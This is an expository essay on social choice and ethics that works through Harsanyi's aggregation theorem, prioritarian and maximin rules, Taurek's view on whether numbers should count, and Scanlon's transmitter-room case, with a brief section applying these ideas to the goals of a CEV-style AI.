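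Ranking plans by the utilitarian sum requires comparing people's gains and losses, but not their levels of well-being. If the Full plan replaces the Partial plan, Ann gains 5, Ben gains 3 and Cal loses 6, so the total rises by 2. Adding 10 to all of Cal's numbers does not change these gains and losses, so the sum gives the same ranking. But Cal would no longer be the worst off under any plan, and maximin would put the Full plan first.

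Doubling Cal's numbers swaps which plan the sum and leximin favour. His loss becomes 12, so the sum now favours the Partial plan. But his welfare under the Full plan rises to 4, the same as Ann's under the Partial plan. The two plans therefore tie under maximin, and leximin favours the Full plan because the second-worst-off person has 9 there and only 6 under the Partial plan. So the claim that "Cal's welfare should count for more" is ambiguous. It may mean that each unit he loses matters more, which helps him under the sum, or that his life is better than the table shows, which hurts him under leximin.

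The economists Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that if we can compare both levels and differences of welfare, and there are at least three people, only leximin and the sum (which may need a way of breaking ties) satisfy four conditions. The rule must be impartial between people, and it must prefer any change that benefits someone and harms no one. The person who will be best off anyway must not always get their way, and people whose welfare is the same in both options must not affect how the options rank. If we also require that tiny changes in welfare never make the ranking jump, leximin fails, because a minute loss to the worst-off person can outweigh any gain to everyone else.

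Prioritarian rules lie between these two. They transform each person's welfare before adding it up, so that a unit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. If the transformation is a square root, raising someone from 1 to 4 adds one to the total, as does raising someone from 4 to 9, so a gain of three units for the worse-off person counts as much as a gain of five for the other. The Full plan ranks above the Partial plan under square roots and cube roots, but the order reverses under fourth roots and logarithms, which give more priority to the worse off. The theorems do not determine how much priority is right.

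Most of these rules also need a zero point. Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the three people's welfare, which produces 162 for the Full plan and 192 for the Partial plan. If we add 2 to every number in the table, the products become 484 and 480, and the Full plan moves ahead, even though everyone's gains and losses and the differences between people are unchanged. So anyone who uses this rule must specify what level of welfare counts as zero. An advantage of multiplying over summing is that doubling all of Cal's numbers doesn't change the ranking, because it doubles all three products.

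The Kolm–Pollak rules give priority to the worse off without a zero point, but they require a fixed unit. They replace each person's welfare u with −e^(−γu), where γ is a positive number, and add up the results. A larger γ gives more priority to the worse off. Adding 2 to everyone's welfare now makes no difference to the ranking. But if γ is 1, dividing every number in the table by ten changes the top-ranked plan from Partial to Full. Defending priority therefore requires knowing more about welfare than defending either maximin or the sum does.

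None of these rules uses the table's last column, which shows what happens to Cal. Blackorby and Bossert present a theorem, which they trace to other economists' work in the late 1970s, that a rule must ignore such information if it meets three conditions: it works for every possible pattern of welfare, it satisfies independence, and it ranks two outcomes as equally good whenever each person is equally well off in both. They defend the third condition because without it, society might make "empty gestures", changes that benefit nobody. That is a fair warning about useless policies, but anyone who thinks it worse for others to maim Cal than for him to suffer the same loss in an accident will reject the condition.

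### Finding a common scale

The theorems show what we could do with comparisons, but not how to make them. One method is to imagine oneself in another person's place, which economists call extended sympathy. An observer asks whether she would rather be Ann under the Partial plan or Cal under the Full plan. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark, 1991) describes the economist John Harsanyi's version, in which the observer imagines having the other person's tastes as well as his circumstances.

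The observer needs those tastes, because otherwise she would learn only how Cal's injury would affect her. If she loves reading and he loves dancing, she may underestimate what the loss of his legs means to him. But after imagining being Cal with his tastes and Ann with hers, the observer still has to decide which of them she would rather be. She can't settle that by Ann's preferences or Cal's, so she has to use some standard of her own, and another careful observer may use a different one. Combining the observers' rankings would then raise Arrow's problem again.

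A more mechanical method, the zero–one rule, assigns 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best. In the table, Ann's welfare runs from 1 to 9, so her 4 under the Partial plan becomes 3/8. Ben's 6 becomes 4/7, and Cal's 8 becomes 6/7. The totals are 2 for the Full plan, about 1.80 for the Partial plan and 1 for No plan.

If these three plans are the only options, the Full plan wins however badly it harms Cal. It is best for Ann and Ben and worst for Cal, so it always scores 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The Partial plan gets 3/8 + 4/7 from Ann and Ben and at most 1 from Cal, for a total below 1.95. A lifetime of torture for Cal would count no more than a moderate injury. Defenders can avoid this by measuring each person's scale from the worst life they could have to the best, but they still have to explain why one person's best life is as good as another's.

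Expensive tastes make it harder to compare one person's loss with another's gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a modest person who is happy with cheap food to someone satisfied only by caviar. If both get their favourite food, the zero–one rule treats them as equally well off. If both get cheap food, it treats the caviar lover as worse off, and a policy of making people equally satisfied would give him more money. That seems unfair to the modest person, particularly if she learned to want little because she never had much.

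The philosopher Daniel Hausman used this unfairness to attack the idea that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. In this sense, a preference is satisfied when the world is as the person prefers it to be, whether or not the person feels satisfied. According to Weintraub (1996), a critic of the argument, Hausman claims that the zero–one rule is the only way to compare how well different people's preferences are satisfied, that the rule is unfair, and that a theory of welfare is wrong if it allows no ethically acceptable comparisons between people.

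Hausman thinks we can compare even less if we have only rankings. According to a summary of *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) that he has called accurate, a ranking has at most three positions that we can match between people: the top, the bottom and somewhere in between. On this view, Robbins was right that we can't compare levels of preference satisfaction, but wrong to blame the limits of introspection. Hausman accepts that people compare each other's welfare all the time, but he sees little reason to think they are comparing the satisfaction of preferences.

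Weintraub argues that Hausman fails to show that the zero–one rule is the only method. She also objects that his last step, if correct, would undermine other plausible theories of welfare. This second objection seems right, because a theory of welfare could be true even if its comparisons were a poor guide to how things should be shared. The caviar lover may be worse off on a cheap diet, and it may still be unfair to spend more on him. But Hausman's argument remains a serious problem for anyone who wants to build humanity's objective out of preferences, because they must have both a way to compare preferences and a reason to think the comparisons are fair.

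Equivalent income is based on people's own preferences and is not meant to measure satisfaction. Cal might earn £30,000 after his injury and consider this exactly as good as earning £12,000 with his health intact, which would make his equivalent income £12,000. Fleurbaey, in *Whither Social Choice?*, recommends the method as a convenient way to include health, security and the environment, which ordinary income leaves out.

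The difficulty is choosing the reference point, which Fleurbaey lists among the open questions. A neighbour might have the same injury and income as Cal but mind the injury less, so that £25,000 in good health would leave him as well off as he is now. Cal is much worse off than this neighbour if the reference point is good health, but they are equally well off if it is the injured state, because both then have an equivalent income of £30,000. Their preferences don't require good health as the reference point, though it may seem the natural choice. The choice of reference prices can cause a similar problem.

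Surveys that ask people how happy or satisfied they are don't need a reference point. But Fleurbaey questions whether the answers reflect people's values, and whether they can be compared between people or over time. One person's 7 out of 10 may describe the same life as another person's 5. If Cal eventually reports the same score as before the injury, he may have recovered his happiness, or he may have lowered his standard for a 7. Either way, he might still give almost anything to regain the use of his legs.

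We could instead compare people's resources, or their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Resources are the easiest to observe, but after the injury Cal needs more money than Ann to get across town. Sen's capability approach addresses this by measuring whether he can get there. According to Fleurbaey, however, the approach tends in practice towards objective measures that don't account for differences in what people care about. If Ann gave up some mobility to live near her family, she could be counted as worse off under an official list of capabilities.

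These methods often disagree in close cases, but they agree in many extreme ones. A starving person has fewer resources and capabilities than a well-fed one, and almost any observer would rather be the well-fed person. We can set an objective before settling on a single scale, provided that the objective requires only rough comparisons.

### When comparisons are only rough

Sen proposed partial comparability as a way to use such comparisons. His example was the burning of Rome. We can conclude that the fire reduced the Romans' total welfare, even though Nero enjoyed it, if we rule out the extreme view that his pleasure outweighed everyone else's misery. We don't need to know exactly how much suffering his pleasure was worth.

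The same reasoning applies to Cal. Let w be the weight of one of his units relative to one of Ann's or Ben's. The totals are then

Full plan: 18 + 2w

Partial plan: 10 + 8w

No plan: 3 + 9w.

The Full plan beats the Partial plan if 18 + 2w is greater than 10 + 8w, which is true when w is less than 4/3. The Full plan beats No plan if w is less than 15/7, or about 2.14. The Partial plan beats No plan if w is less than 7.

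Suppose the evidence shows only that w is between 1 and 2. Both plans then beat No plan at every possible weight, but the Full plan beats the Partial plan at some weights and loses at others, so the two remain unranked. This partial ordering is still useful because it rules out doing nothing. Better evidence could complete it, but only by placing the whole range on one side of 4/3. A much narrower range of 1.3 to 1.4 would still leave the two plans unranked.

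We need a reason for the range to exclude the weight of ten that Robbins's believer in caste would give members of his own group. People's similar bodies and similar responses to hunger and injury are evidence against so large a difference, though they don't fix the limits at exactly 1 and 2. The exact limits hardly matter for a judgement that holds throughout a generous range. For example, the Partial plan would still beat No plan if the upper limit were 6.

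Uncertainty about Cal's scale also matters less as more people benefit. If the Full plan fed a thousand people like Ann and a thousand like Ben while maiming only Cal, they would together gain 8,000 units more than under the Partial plan, and he would lose 6w. Cal's units would have to weigh more than 1,333 times as much as theirs for the sum to favour the Partial plan. Few people who object to maiming him believe his units weigh anywhere near that much. Maximin would still favour the Partial plan, however many people the Full plan fed.

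## Does rational choice under risk require adding up welfare?

We have assumed so far that the results of the plans for Ann, Ben and Cal are certain. Real plans are gambles, since a harvest may fail or a treatment may not work. In the 1950s Harsanyi argued that thinking about gambles does much to settle the choice between adding up welfare and the alternatives. He claimed that a planner who handles risk rationally and never overrules a unanimous preference must add up people's utilities.

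### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. A person who follows it gives each outcome a number, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results, and prefers the gamble with the highest total. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that people choose as if they did this whenever their preferences meet a few axioms. People must rank all gambles consistently, and small enough changes in probability must not reverse their preferences. Their preferences must also satisfy independence, which is a different condition from Arrow's of the same name. For example, someone who prefers a loaf to an apple must also prefer a half chance of a loaf to a half chance of an apple when the other half of each gamble is the same.

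In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi applied these axioms to a whole society. The usual modern form of his aggregation theorem has three assumptions and uses the same probabilities for everyone.

- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms.
- The planner's preferences between gambles satisfy them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner. If at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the planner prefers the first.

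It follows that the planner ranks gambles by a weighted sum,

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

where U₁ is the first person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, a₁ is a positive weight, and so on. The constant b makes no difference to the ranking.

A single food ration is enough to show how the proof works. Ann and Ben each have a utility of 1 if they eat and 0 if they don't. Let the planner's utility be 0 if nobody eats, a if only Ann eats, and b if only Ben eats. Take any policy that gives Ann an expected utility of 0.3 and Ben 0.6. A lottery that feeds Ann with probability 0.3, Ben with probability 0.6, and nobody with probability 0.1 gives them the same expected utilities. Ann and Ben are therefore indifferent between the policy and the lottery, so the planner must be too. By expected utility theory, the lottery is worth 0.3a + 0.6b to the planner, so the policy is worth the same.

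Unanimity makes the planner's utility depend only on Ann's and Ben's utilities, and expected utility theory makes that dependence linear. The argument also covers outcomes in which both people eat. An even chance of feeding both or neither gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, and so does a coin toss for the single ration. The planner must therefore value the two gambles equally, which is possible only if feeding both is worth exactly a + b. The assumptions rule out the bonus that someone who cares about equality might want to give that outcome because nobody goes without.

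### What a planner gives up by not adding

Suppose Ann and Ben can either toss a coin for the ration or each take a smaller amount of food for a certain utility of 0.45. The toss leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1), so it gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, and both want to toss. A maximin planner refuses the toss because somebody will end up with 0 whichever way the coin lands. The planner would refuse even if the sure option gave them only 0.01 each.

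Rules that give less extreme priority to the worse off have the same problem. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, compare two coin tosses. In the first, the coin decides which of two people gets a utility of 9 and which gets 81. In the second, the utilities are 25 and 64. Each person's expected utility is 45 from the first toss and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. A planner who adds up the square roots of final utilities gets 3 + 9 = 12 for the first and 5 + 8 = 13 for the second, and so chooses the second against both people's preferences.

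This seems to me a serious charge against such planners, because they override what everyone wants on behalf of people who, knowing all the facts, would rather they didn't. The charge doesn't apply directly to the Full plan, since Cal knows that he is the one it would maim and objects to it. It would apply if the plan chose its victim by lot from a million people and the food was worth the risk to each of them. The theorem extends from unanimous cases like this lottery to conflicts like Cal's by requiring the planner to be consistent across all gambles. Whether a planner may treat a certain loss to one person like a small risk to everyone depends partly on whether that kind of trade is acceptable between people with separate lives.

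### How much Cal's loss counts

The theorem shows that the weights exist and are positive, but not how large they are. For example, suppose Cal is indifferent between paying the tax in the Partial plan and a gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of the Full plan and otherwise No plan. Many scales represent this attitude equally well. Here are two of them, with the totals they produce if Ann's and Ben's numbers don't change.

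| | Full plan | Partial plan | No plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cal's utility, first scale | 2 | 8.993 | 9 |
| Cal's utility, second scale | −991 | 8 | 9 |
| Total, first scale | **20** | 18.993 | 12 |
| Total, second scale | −973 | **18** | 12 |

Cal makes the same choices on both scales. Moving from the first to the second gives his utility about 143 times as much weight, and Harsanyi's theorem permits either weight. A planner could therefore maim Cal or only tax him, and satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions in both cases.

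Mongin (1994) points out in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that classical utilitarians always gave people equal weights. The theorem does not require equal weights, so it does not establish their view. Harsanyi later proposed choosing the individual scales so that the weights are equal. This is always possible, because multiplying a person's utilities by ten and dividing their weight by ten leaves the weighted sum unchanged. But according to Mongin and Pivato, none of the theorem's assumptions justifies choosing the scales this way. They prefer Harsanyi's earlier view that each observer arrives at a personal set of weights.

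His impartial observer theorem, which he first sketched in 1953, reaches equal weights in a different way. It adds equal chances to extended sympathy, so the observer imagines being equally likely to be any member of society. If the observer obeys expected utility theory and agrees with each person about which of two situations is better for that person, the observer ranks situations by the average of everyone's utilities. If we treat the numbers in the original welfare table as utilities, the average ranks the plans in the same order as the sum did, with the Full plan first.

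Rawls argued that people behind what he called a veil of ignorance should use maximin rather than assign equal probabilities and maximize expected utility. The observer also still needs a common scale for comparing being Ann with being Cal, a problem that extended sympathy left unsolved. Mongin and Pivato add that an observer who sets aside all personal preferences still has some attitude to risk, and that another observer may have a different one. Observers who assume equal chances of being each person may therefore still disagree.

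Although the weights are open, they cannot vary with the number of people who benefit. Karnofsky (2022), in *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, emphasises that a benefit to a million similar people must count a million times as much as the same benefit to one of them. On the second scale, the Full plan leaves Cal 999 units worse off than the Partial plan does, while each pair of people like Ann and Ben gains 8. If the planner gives every such person a weight of 1, the gains of 125 pairs are enough to outweigh his injury.

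### Whether these utilities measure welfare

Utilitarians want to add up welfare, and Harsanyi's theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Sen objected that nothing in the theorem connects the two, and that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" that he could show add up to social welfare. For example, Cal's attitude to the gamble makes the injury 1,000 times as large a loss as the tax on any scale that represents his choices, but in the original welfare table it was seven times as large. Cal may be unusually cautious about a loss of that size, or the table may be wrong, but we cannot tell which from his choices between gambles.

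Weymark gave the objection a mathematical form. The numbers in expected utility theory are convenient because multiplying them by probabilities and adding the results ranks gambles correctly. Cubing each gamble's expected utility gives the same ranking. The planner then no longer ranks gambles by the sum of the individual numbers, although nobody's preferences have changed. Weymark concluded that the linearity in Harsanyi's formula has no ethical significance.

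The choice of measure also affects which plan ranks first. Suppose the original table correctly records welfare, and each person's utility is the logarithm of their welfare, so everyone is cautious about gambling with it. With equal weights, Harsanyi's planner would add up the logarithms and rank the Partial plan first. The theorem therefore allows the planner to give priority to people whose lives go badly if that priority matches their own caution about risk, but it rules out giving them more priority than that.

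Greaves (2016), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "welfare" ever had the precise meaning his critics need. Before decision theory, utilitarians could say that one life went better than another, but there were several possible ways to say how much better, and the word "welfare" as they used it may not have picked out any of them. If so, Harsanyi was proposing a way to make a vague word precise, not confusing utility with some other well-defined quantity. He then showed that, in this sense of "welfare", the good of society is a sum. Greaves calls the critics' objection "a semantic storm in a teacup". She sets aside comparisons between people, and so does not address how much weight Cal should have.

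Her argument is a good answer to the charge that Harsanyi changed the subject, but it makes his conclusion less informative for a planner. If "welfare" is vague enough to allow several scales, then "the sum of welfare" corresponds to several rankings. A prioritarian can accept Harsanyi's formula, measure welfare differently, and still favour the worse off.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, argue more directly, starting with a classical utilitarian who already ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of people's welfare, measured on a scale that has nothing to do with risk. They assume that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to gambles while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that, if people's situations vary enough, the utilitarian's welfare scale must itself be a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale. Any other planner who meets the conditions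 must then use a weighted sum of the same welfare numbers, possibly with unequal weights.

This shows that classical utilitarians have good reason to accept Harsanyi's way of measuring welfare if they also accept his assumptions about risk. It gives prioritarians much less reason to do so, because the proof starts by assuming someone who adds up welfare. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) accepts that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse pointed out. But he denies that this feature provides a compelling ethical reason to measure welfare by the theory's utilities.

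### A fair chance of the ration

Other critics have rejected the assumption that a planner must obey expected utility theory. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond described a case like this one. Ann and Ben are equally hungry, and a planner has one ration, which can't be divided. The planner could give it to Ann or toss a coin for it. If the planner is indifferent between feeding Ann and feeding Ben, independence requires indifference between feeding Ann outright and tossing the coin, because either result of the toss is as good as feeding Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better, since it gives Ben a fair chance.

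In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) support this intuition with a legal case. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said that those in the boat should have drawn lots, because only a lottery would have put people with equal rights on an equal footing. He also thought it would guard against partiality.

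Harsanyi replied that accidents of birth and life history already act as a lottery that decides who ends up with which claims, and he saw no reason to think a bureaucratic lottery fairer. He also argued that Diamond's planner would have to keep tossing forever, because if a toss is better than giving Ann the ration, it should still be better after Ann has won the first toss.

Epstein and Segal answer both points by making the planner take past chances into account. Once Ann has won a fair toss, she and Ben no longer have equal claims, so there is no reason for another. If nature has already given people equal chances, the planner need not add a lottery either. Epstein and Segal go on to prove a rival theorem. They keep Harsanyi's assumptions about individuals and unanimity but replace independence for the planner with a preference for randomising between equally good options that different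 people favour, together with a symmetry condition. The planner's ranking then takes the form of a quadratic function of people's utilities. One example for two people is

W = u₁² + u₂² + 4u₁u₂.

Applied to the utilities people expect before the toss, this gives 1 for feeding Ann outright, 1.5 for the toss and 1.215 for a certain 0.45 each. The planner therefore prefers the toss to feeding Ann outright, as Diamond wanted, and to the smaller certain meals, as Ann and Ben both do. So a planner can care about fairness and respect unanimity without simply adding up utilities.

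The drawback is that the planner cannot judge a situation only by what may still happen. In an example from the same paper, one of two people can receive a treatment worth 10 units, and there are two units of money to share. One unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and two units are worth 3. The planner multiplies the two people's expected utilities, and the best plan is to toss a coin for the treatment and split the money equally. But if the planner applies the same formula again after the toss, all the money goes to the loser, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. If people foresee this, each expects 6.5 instead of the 7 they would expect under the original plan. To keep to that plan, the planner has to take into account the chance of treatment that the loser had before the toss.

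Some people will find this unreasonable, but we often accept a result partly because the procedure was fair. Defenders of expected utility can also count the procedure as part of the outcome. If losing a fair toss is better for Ben than never having had a chance, his utility should reflect that, and the sum may then favour the toss. The theorem still holds, but the planner's sum then depends on how people were treated as well as on who ate.

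Egalitarians disagree about whether people's expectations or their results should be equal. Mongin and Pivato report an example from the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, in which one option gives two people 3 and 1 for certain and the other is a fair coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4). The toss gives both people an expectation of 2, but the result is more unequal either way. Planners who want equal results typically spend more on preventing disasters that pose a small risk to everyone but severely harm the few people they strike.

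### When people agree for incompatible reasons

The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. This is reasonable for a coin toss but not for a drought or a war. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to such cases by deriving a person's own probabilities, as well as utilities, from their preferences. Mongin proved in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't extend in the same way. If two people and a planner all satisfy Savage's axioms, the planner respects unanimity, and the two people have different utilities but agree about at least one choice, the two people must assign the same probability to every event.

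Suppose Ann thinks the chance of a drought is 60 percent and Ben thinks it is 40 percent. A planner who adds up their expected utilities with equal weights multiplies Ann's utility in a drought by 0.6 and Ben's by 0.4. If there is no drought, the multipliers are 0.4 for Ann and 0.6 for Ben. The planner would favour Ann in a drought and Ben otherwise, only because their forecasts differ. Savage's axioms forbid this because they require the planner to use the same standard for deciding who should get what, whether or not there is a drought.

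The two duellists who each overestimate their chances show why respect for unanimity may be the faulty assumption. Suppose that for each man winning is worth 1, death −2, and calling off the duel 0. Each believes he has an 80 percent chance of winning and so expects 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer to fight. But fighting is worthwhile only for a man with more than a two-thirds chance of winning, and they can't both have that. One will win and the other will die, for a total of −1.

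Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, named such cases "spurious unanimity" and argued that a unanimous preference should not bind society when people hold it for conflicting reasons. Society can defer to what the duellists value without accepting their estimates of the odds.

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed respecting unanimity only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. The planner then adds up utilities for final outcomes and uses a weighted average of people's probabilities. But people can agree on the relevant probabilities and still all be wrong in a way that the planner could detect. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, Ann and Ben both start by giving three possible states of the world probabilities of 49, 2 and 49 percent. Ann learns that the third state is false, and Ben learns that the first is false. Both now give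 the middle state a probability of about 4 percent, so both favour a policy that succeeds unless the middle state is true. A planner who combines their information knows that the middle state is true and that the policy will fail.

Planners could instead ask what each person would prefer given the probabilities best supported by the available evidence. If everyone uses those probabilities, Harsanyi's theorem applies again. But its defenders have to accept that a planner may sometimes overrule everybody. They can still object to maximin, because a planner who follows it in the coin toss for the ration overrules two people who have made no mistake about the facts.

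### A machine that acts for everyone

The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applied the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. According to the post, the AI should maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, since any other rule, including one that adds a term for equality, could lead it to a choice that everyone opposes. The post argued that equality is good only because people dislike risk, and that their utilities already reflect that dislike.

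The author also defended adding up utilities with an argument that doesn't assume the machine itself follows expected utility theory. Suppose three outcomes give two people utilities of (0, 4), (1, 1) and (4, 0), and the machine is equally likely to face a choice between the first two or between the last two. A machine that follows maximin picks (1, 1) each time, so each person's expected utility is 1. A machine that adds utilities picks (0, 4) in one case and (4, 0) in the other, so each person's expected utility is 2. Before knowing which choice the machine will face, both people would prefer the one that adds.

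Other participants in the discussion questioned whether the theorem fits the problem, because it assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. If the machine counted whoever was alive when it was switched on, people would have a reason to raise more children who shared their values, or even to kill people who didn't. The author replied that, where people's beliefs differ, the machine could make better forecasts than anyone else and consider what people would want if they had its forecasts.

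One participant raised a harder objection, based on bargaining. Suppose one agent wants at least 90 percent of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants the same for staples. If they fight, each has a 30 percent chance of winning. A machine that leaves neither worse off than fighting would must prefer an even lottery between paperclips and staples to either one for certain, which independence forbids. The agents could toss a coin first and then build a machine that maximises the winner's utility. But the participant found this unsatisfying, because the agents would have reached the compromise themselves and the machine would not embody what they jointly want.

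Critics of adding worry about a "utility monster", someone who gets so much more utility from resources than other people that maximizing the sum would give that person nearly everything. In the discussion, the author pointed out that the machine could multiply the monster's utility by a small weight. The theorem doesn't specify that weight. One participant predicted that many of the people able to build or pay for such a machine would want more than a one in seven billion share of the future. The author agreed that they could insist on a scale biased in their favour, since there was no objective way to define an unbiased one.

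## Can many small benefits outweigh one severe harm?

Anyone who adds up utilities must accept that enough small benefits can outweigh any finite loss. If one person loses 1,000 units and two million others gain a thousandth of a unit each, the total rises by 1,000. Many people who would save five lives rather than one still reject this conclusion.

If they are picturing someone who maims Cal to feed other people, their refusal may have nothing to do with adding up benefits. A case in which Cal was injured by accident, and a planner can pay for either his cure or the food, avoids this problem.

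### Tossing a coin between one life and five

The philosopher John Taurek thought that numbers should not count even when everyone stands to lose the same thing. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagines that he owns a drug and that six strangers will die without it. One needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five.

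Taurek starts by arguing that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone, and that if a friend of David's owned it, the friend could give it to him. He infers that nobody has a duty to save the five unless they have made a promise or hold some special office. He thinks that if five deaths were so much worse than one that everyone had a duty to prevent them, merely liking David could not cancel that duty.

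Taurek also doubts that the five deaths are worse than David's. If told that they were, David could ask, "Worse for whom?" They are worse for the five, but David's death is worse for him. None of the five loses more because four others die too, so nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's. Taurek would rescue five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, since together they are worth more to him. But he cares about a person's loss because of what it means to that person.

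Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that Taurek had overlooked agent-relative permissions, which depend on who is acting. David may keep the drug because he would die without it, and his friend would lose someone dear. A stranger who owned the drug would lose neither his life nor someone dear by giving it up. Without this distinction, Taurek must say that a bystander may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die, since the first stranger could permissibly save his own arm. Taurek accepts this, but few others would.

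Derek Parfit also thought that a sum of suffering made sense. A person can sensibly judge that fifty headaches over a lifetime would involve more suffering than one migraine, even though they never feel all fifty at once. If fifty people have one such headache each, the total suffering is about the same as if one person had all fifty. This is a good answer to the charge that the sum is meaningless. But Taurek could accept that one side involves more suffering and still deny that David must give way for that reason.

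Another reply appeals to individual complaints instead of sums. Suppose a rescuer would toss a coin to decide between saving David and saving Ann, and then finds that Ben could be saved along with Ann. If the rescuer still tosses the coin, Ben's presence has made no difference to the decision. The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon argue that Ben could reasonably complain about this, because David's presence did make a difference. Without David, the rescuer would have saved Ann. Pummer (2022), in *Saving the Many or the Few*, gives each member of a larger group a similar complaint. If a rescuer saves one person and lets three drown, each of the three can ask why the rescuer let three people drown to save that person but would not let one drown to save her.

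Taurek could answer that Ben does count, because he gets the same even chance as everyone else. A weighted lottery that gave Ann and Ben a two-in-three chance and David a one-in-three chance would also meet the demand that Ben make a difference. The complaint is therefore a better argument against an even coin toss than for always saving the larger group. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* defends tossing a coin when the groups are almost the same size, such as 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001. The fairness of the toss may then matter more than the one extra life, but anyone who makes that comparison is already letting numbers count.

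Overlapping groups are a further problem for Taurek, as he acknowledged in a footnote. Suppose the rescuer can save Ann alone, Ann and Ben together, or David alone. Saving Ann and Ben is surely better than saving only Ann, yet Taurek would toss a coin between saving David and either of the other options. If he tossed coins only between equally good options, these judgements would contradict each other. Cohen (2014) argues in *Don't Count on Taurek* that the view does lead to inconsistent choices. Taurek could avoid the contradiction by leaving David's rescue unranked against the other two, as a partial ordering allows, but then he would have no complete ranking of outcomes for humanity to use. He would probably accept that, since he doubted that outcomes can be better or worse except for someone.

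His view is less radical for public institutions. He accepts that if a volcano erupts on an island, a Coast Guard captain may have a duty to sail to the end where most people are waiting. The islanders own the ship together, and if none of them knows where they will be when disaster strikes, a policy of saving the most people gives each of them the best chance of rescue. The argument fails if some islanders know that they live at the less crowded end. Parfit proposes saving the larger group but excusing the minority from paying for the ship.

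### The worker in the transmitter room

Someone can let five deaths outweigh one and still refuse to let many small pleasures outweigh agony. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes Scanlon's best-known example in full. Jones is in the transmitter room of a television station, where electrical equipment has fallen on his arm. His hand is crushed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. To free him, the station would have to stop broadcasting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match will last another hour, and waiting until it ends will not make his injury worse.

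Suppose that an hour of this pain is ten million times as bad as missing fifteen minutes of football. If a billion people are watching, their combined loss from an interruption is a hundred times his loss from waiting. Anyone who ranks outcomes by adding up everyone's losses must leave him there. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. Bertram doubted that this conviction is common.

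Scanlon's explanation comes from his contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In the theory's simplest form, people can object to a principle only on behalf of a single individual. Jones can object to an hour of agony, and each viewer can object to missing part of a match. Nobody can object to the billion viewers' combined loss, because no single person suffers it.

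In his 2016 talk *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit argued that Scanlon had misdiagnosed the utilitarian mistake. He imagined a doctor who must choose between a treatment that would greatly extend Jack's life and one that would give five more years to each of many other people. All of them are now 25. The table shows the ages at which they would die.

| Without any treatment | Doctor chooses Jack's treatment | Doctor chooses the other treatment |
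|---|---|---|
| Jack dies at 30, others at 70 | Jack 70, others 70 | Jack 30, others 75 |
| Everyone dies at 30 | Jack 70, others 30 | Jack 35, others 35 |

In both rows, Jack has far more at stake than anyone else. Parfit finds it plausible to choose Jack's treatment in the first row, even if the other treatment would help twenty people or more. In the second row, he thinks it clearly wrong to give Jack a long life when a million others could each have five more years instead. Jack is worse off than the others in the first row but not in the second. Parfit concludes that we should favour Jack when he is worse off, and that we can do so while still adding up benefits.

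This seems right about Jack, but it does not establish Scanlon's verdict about Jones. Even if we counted Jones's pain fifty times over because he is badly off, the viewers' combined losses would still be twice as large. Some viewers may have had much harder lives than he has. Parfit argued in 1978 that past suffering matters when we decide who is worst off, so priority to the worse off might favour those viewers over Jones. Anyone who would rescue Jones however large the audience needs a principle that limits how far small losses can be added together.

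### From a death to a headache

The philosopher Alastair Norcross rejects any such limit. In a 1997 paper, he argued in small steps that some number of headaches would be worse than a premature death. One death seems less bad than a larger number of people being totally paralyzed for life. That seems less bad than an even larger number having a slightly milder disability, and so on down to a headache. Suppose that nine steps are enough, and that each requires ten times as many people for the milder harm to be worse. If "worse than" is transitive, a billion headaches are then worse than one death.

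One response is to reject a step, which means accepting that the list includes a harm that no number of slightly milder harms could outweigh. This is hard to believe if the steps are small enough, and it fits badly with how people compare harms within their own lives. Parfit pointed out that a person would rather have one day of agony than a thousand days of pain if the agony is only fifty times as intense. So the agony is not infinitely worse than the pain, and anyone who treats it as infinitely worse when the days of pain fall on different people has to explain why the comparison changes.

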